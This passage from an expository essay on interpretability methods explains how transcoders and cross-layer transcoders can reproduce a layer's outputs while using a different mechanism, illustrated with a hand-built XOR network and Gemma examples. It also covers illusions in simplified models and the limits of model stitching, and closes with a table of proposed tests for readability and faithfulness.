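| (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) | (0.6, 0, 0) |
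| (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

The substitute matches the layer's output exactly on the repeated input and on every input with a single non-zero number. It fails completely on (1, 1, 0), but if such inputs are rare in the training data, the failure hardly raises the reconstruction error.

The Jacobian reveals the difference at (1, 1, 1), where the outputs agree. In the original, each output depends only on its own input, so the Jacobian has ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. In the substitute, only the datapoint feature is active, and every output depends equally on all three inputs, so all nine entries are 1. Olah therefore adds a penalty on the squared difference between the two matrices,

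‖J_MLP − J_transcoder‖²

which is 6 in this example, because six entries differ by 1. For large layers this is too expensive to compute directly, but the average of ‖(J_MLP − J_transcoder)v‖² over suitable random vectors v gives the same answer. With v made of random signs, the value here is 12 for two of the eight possible vectors and 4 for the other six, and the average is 6.

With this penalty, the datapoint feature disappeared in Olah's experiment, but the features for the three repeated numbers remained slightly distorted. He doesn't regard the problem as solved. A transcoder could learn to match the Jacobian with features that have large weights but are barely active. A perfect match may not be desirable either. If a layer spreads one feature over ten neurons that also represent other things, its Jacobian will contain one strong response for that feature and nine weak ones that are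 by-products of the sharing. The low Jacobian alignment that Shabalin and Piotrowski measured therefore doesn't prove that transcoders use the wrong mechanism.

### Two steps that become one

Olah notes that a transcoder has limited room to diverge from the model, because it has to reproduce its layer's output after a single nonlinear step. He compares this to two sorting programs whose memory has to match after every operation, which probably makes them the same program. Cross-layer transcoders have more freedom, because their features also write to later layers and one nonlinear step can replace several.

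*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* tests this with a network that the researchers wired by hand. It computes (a XOR b) AND (c XOR d), where each input is 1 for true or −1 for false, and XOR means that exactly one of the two is true. The first MLP has four neurons:

e = ReLU(a − b − 1), f = ReLU(b − a − 1)

g = ReLU(c − d − 1), h = ReLU(d − c − 1)

If a is true and b is false, e = 1, and in every other case e = 0. The second MLP has one neuron, which combines the results:

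i = ReLU(e + f + g + h − 1)

For a = 1, b = −1, c = 1 and d = −1, both e and g are 1, so i = 1. If c and d are equal, only e is 1 and i = 0.

The researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder on all 16 possible inputs. It reproduced both MLPs perfectly, but none of its second-layer features was ever active. Four of its eight working features each detect one of the four input combinations for which the answer is true, and write the final answer directly. The other four detect a failed XOR and cancel the intermediate results. The transcoder is therefore a one-step lookup table, whereas the network computes the answer in two steps. Separate transcoders for each layer also reconstructed everything perfectly but kept the second step.

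An attribution graph from the cross-layer version would therefore connect the inputs directly to the answer and show no influence from e, f, g or h, even though i depends only on those four in the real network.

The training loss favours this shortcut. Once a feature is active, letting it write to more layers adds little to the usual penalty, which depends on the length of all its decoder vectors joined together. If each vector has length 1, a feature that writes to four layers has a joint length of √4 = 2, while four separate features would have a total of 4. The researchers proposed adding up the lengths of the individual vectors instead, but had not tested this. A commenter who tried a similar change on a Qwen 3 model reported that it made little difference to how activity was spread over the layers.

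For real language models, the evidence is indirect because nobody knows the true circuits. In the smallest GPT-2, the first layer of a cross-layer transcoder often had more than three times as many active features as later layers, while separate transcoders, trained together in the same way, had about the same number in every layer. In Gemma 2 2B, nearly all the influence on the model's top prediction came from features in the first two layers of a cross-layer transcoder, whereas with separate transcoders the influence built up steadily over the layers. A shortcut would produce this concentration in the early layers, but so would a faithful cross-layer transcoder if many features arise early and persist, because it represents each feature once, where it first appears.

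In one example, Gemma has memorised the MIT licence, a standard software licence, and predicts "sell" after "publish, distribute, sublicense, and/or". The cross-layer graph connects individual words to the answer, which looks like pure memorisation. The graph from separate transcoders also contains general features for lists of present-tense verbs. These features were active in 11 of 20 new passages with such lists and in none of 20 control passages. Changing them in Gemma changed its prediction from "sell" to "selling", and had a similar effect on an invented licence that Gemma can't have memorised. So Gemma probably has some general mechanism for verb forms that the cross-layer graph doesn't show. The researchers accept that the separate transcoders could instead be at fault, by adding intermediate steps that Gemma doesn't use.

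### Do only new inputs matter?

One commenter on the work cared about a wrong mechanism only if it led to wrong predictions on new inputs, and asked for an input on which the lookup table fails. One of the researchers replied that two circuits can give the same output for every input and still be different.

The XOR network supports the researcher more than one might expect. A simple lookup table for it has four features such as

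ReLU(a − b + c − d − 3)

which is 1 only for a = 1, b = −1, c = 1, d = −1 among the 16 inputs. The other three have the same form with different signs. Adding the four together gives exactly the network's answer i, not only for the 16 training inputs but for all values of a, b, c and d between −1 and 1. To find a disagreement, one has to go outside that range. With a = 2, b = −1 and c = d = 1, the network gives 1 and the table gives 0.

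Changing an intermediate result reveals the difference. If a researcher sets e to zero in the original network when the answer is true, i drops from 1 to 0. The same change has no effect in the table, because its answer doesn't depend on e. The table is sufficient for someone who only wants to predict answers within the normal range. But someone who wants to edit the network, or check that it really performs an intermediate calculation, would get a wrong answer from the table even on inputs where its predictions are perfect.

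Simplified models still often fail to match the original on new inputs. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, trained small transformers to close nested brackets of 20 types. The models reached almost perfect accuracy on arrangements they had never seen. The team then reduced the queries and keys of the second attention layer to four dimensions. On familiar arrangements, the simplified model made nearly all the same predictions as the original, but on new ones its predictions differed considerably.

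The error can also go the other way. Friedman and colleagues forced the same attention layer to put all its weight on the highest-scoring token. The simplified model matched the original well on new arrangements of brackets, but it did slightly better than the original on sequences with deeper nesting than in training, where the original's accuracy was about 75 percent. An engineer who studied the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

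They found a similar gap in models that predict computer code. For one attention head that helps to copy earlier names, a simplified version preserved 75 percent of the original's correct predictions of repeated names in Java, the language of the training data, and as few as 61 percent in languages the model hadn't seen. The gap was larger for tasks that require precise rules, such as closing brackets, than for predicting spaces or common keywords. A substitute that seems accurate on average text may fail on the parts of a task that researchers most want to explain.

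### What model stitching can and can't establish

Model stitching replaces the first part of one trained network with the first part of another. Researchers pass an input through the early layers of network A, called the sender, apply a simple trained map s, and pass the result to the later layers of network B, the receiver:

output = B_late(s(A_early(x)))

Researchers freeze both networks, A and B, and train only s, the layer that joins them. If the combination is as accurate as B, they have usually concluded that A and B represent similar information at that point. Several teams found that they could stitch together networks with different starting weights or training objectives with little loss of accuracy, which suggested that successful networks all learn much the same thing.

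Smith, Mannering and Marcu (2025) show in *Functional Alignment Can Mislead* that this conclusion doesn't follow. They trained one network to recognise plain coloured squares and another to recognise grey digits. The digit network scored 99.0 percent on its own task. When its later layers received input from the colour network through a stitch, they sorted the colours with 100 percent accuracy, although the images contained no digits. Another network scored 78.0 percent at recognising the songs of ten birds. Its later layers could sort ten kinds of photographs with 88.4 percent accuracy when the stitch came just before the final layer.

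The representations stitched into a network don't have to come from another network. Smith and colleagues made up ten random vectors, one for each class, and added noise to produce thousands of examples of each. They could stitch these into a network that classifies digits at every point they tried. When they did the same with a network that classifies ImageNet photographs, accuracy was below 5 percent at the two earliest points and between 96.6 and 100 percent at the later ones.

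Smith and colleagues explain the successes by clustering. If the sender puts each class in its own region, the stitch only has to move each region to a place where the receiver gives the desired label. This is easy just before the final layer, because a matrix can send ten vectors to any ten targets as long as none of the ten vectors is a linear combination of the others. Random vectors with hundreds of entries almost always meet that condition. In line with this explanation, accuracy fell when they added more noise and the clusters began to overlap. They could also stitch a digit network to itself so that it called every 0 a 1, every 1 a 2, and so on.

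Some of these tests train the stitch on a task the receiver never learned, which is more permissive than ordinary stitching. But the problem also appears in ordinary stitching. On pictures where colour and digit always go together, Smith and colleagues stitched a network that used only colour into one that used only the digit's shape, and the combination was more accurate than the receiver alone.

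A successful stitch does support a weaker conclusion, that the sender's vectors already contain the information the combined network needs to answer correctly. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that this follows because a fixed map can't create information. A stitch from A to B may work even when one from B to A fails, because later layers often discard information.

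Stitching gives another reason not to judge a layer by a substitute trained on correct labels. *How not to Stitch Representations to Measure Similarity* (2024) finds that stitches trained this way can score well even when they send the receiver vectors very different from those it normally gets. These stitches also fail a basic check because they don't identify the matching layers of two networks with the same architecture. The paper examines a stricter alternative, fitting the stitch directly to the receiver's own vectors, much as researchers fit a linear map to a layer's recorded outputs. Even a direct fit covers only the available inputs. *Grounding Functional Similarity by Invariance-Aware Model Stitching* (2025) illustrates how two functions can match perfectly on the available data but differ elsewhere. It attributes stitching's failures to not accounting for which input changes have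 no effect on each model.

### Testing readability and mechanism separately

Defenders of replacement are in a better position than ProPublica was with COMPAS, because they have access to the original. They can run a layer on any input, compute its Jacobian and alter its parts. This makes it practical to check small parts one at a time, as Helm-Burger proposes. But checking each part isn't sufficient, because the connections between parts can be wrong even when every part is right. The cross-layer transcoder reproduced both MLPs of the XOR network without error but did not show that one depends on the other.

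Matching the original layer by layer limits how far a substitute can diverge from it. For example, separate transcoders kept the intermediate step in the XOR network. But Olah's datapoint feature shows that a substitute can still diverge within a single layer, and repeated text is common enough in training data that this could well happen in practice.

A substitute can also be useful without explaining anything. An engineer who replaces attention to save memory needs the new network to be accurate, and can test that directly. Rudin's complaint about misleading explanations does not apply in this case unless someone presents the new layer as an explanation of the old one.

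For everyone else, the two complaints call for different tests:

| Complaint | Test | Result that would answer it |
|---|---|---|
| The substitute is unreadable | People or several different language models predict its features' activity from written descriptions alone | The network runs on these predictions much better than under zero ablation |
| The substitute is unreadable | People predict how editing one part of the substitute will change its output | They are right much more often than with shuffled descriptions |
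| It works differently from the layer | Compare outputs and Jacobians on inputs unlike the training data | The match is about as good as on ordinary data |
| It works differently from the layer | Change an intermediate result in both networks | Later results change in the same way |
| It works differently from the layer | Fit the same kind of substitute to a network with a known circuit | It recovers the circuit's steps |

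Olah's example also suggests an experiment on a language model. Researchers could train two transcoders on the same MLP from the same random starting weights, but repeat one passage thousands of times in the training data of only one. If only that transcoder learned a feature for the passage, the feature would come from the transcoder's training and not from the model, since both transcoders were trained on the same MLP.
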